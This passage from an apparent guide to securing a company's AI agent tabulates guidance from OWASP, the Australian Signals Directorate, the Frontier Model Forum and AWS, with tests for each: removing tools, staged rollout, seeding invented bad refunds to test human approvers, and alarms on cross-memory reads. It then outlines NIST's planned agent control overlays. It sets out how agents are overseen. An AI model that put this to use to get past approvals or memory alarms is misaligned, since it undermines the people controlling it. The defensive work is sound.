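| OWASP | Give the agent no more autonomy than it needs | Remove each tool in turn and rerun past tickets; drop any tool that no ticket needs |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Start with low-risk tasks and expand in stages | Set the results the agent must achieve before each new tool |
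| Frontier Model Forum | Have a person confirm high-stakes actions | Mix invented bad refunds into the approver's queue and count the refusals |
| AWS | Separate memory and raise an alarm on attempts to cross | Try to read A's note as B; the read fails and the alarm goes off |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more specific guidance. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to AI. The project plans separate sets of controls for single agents and multi-agent systems. As of its October 2026 update, the only outline available for review covers predictive AI.

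NIST also summarized public comments on agent security in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Until the agent controls are ready, the company can choose controls from the existing catalogue and write its own pass conditions for them.
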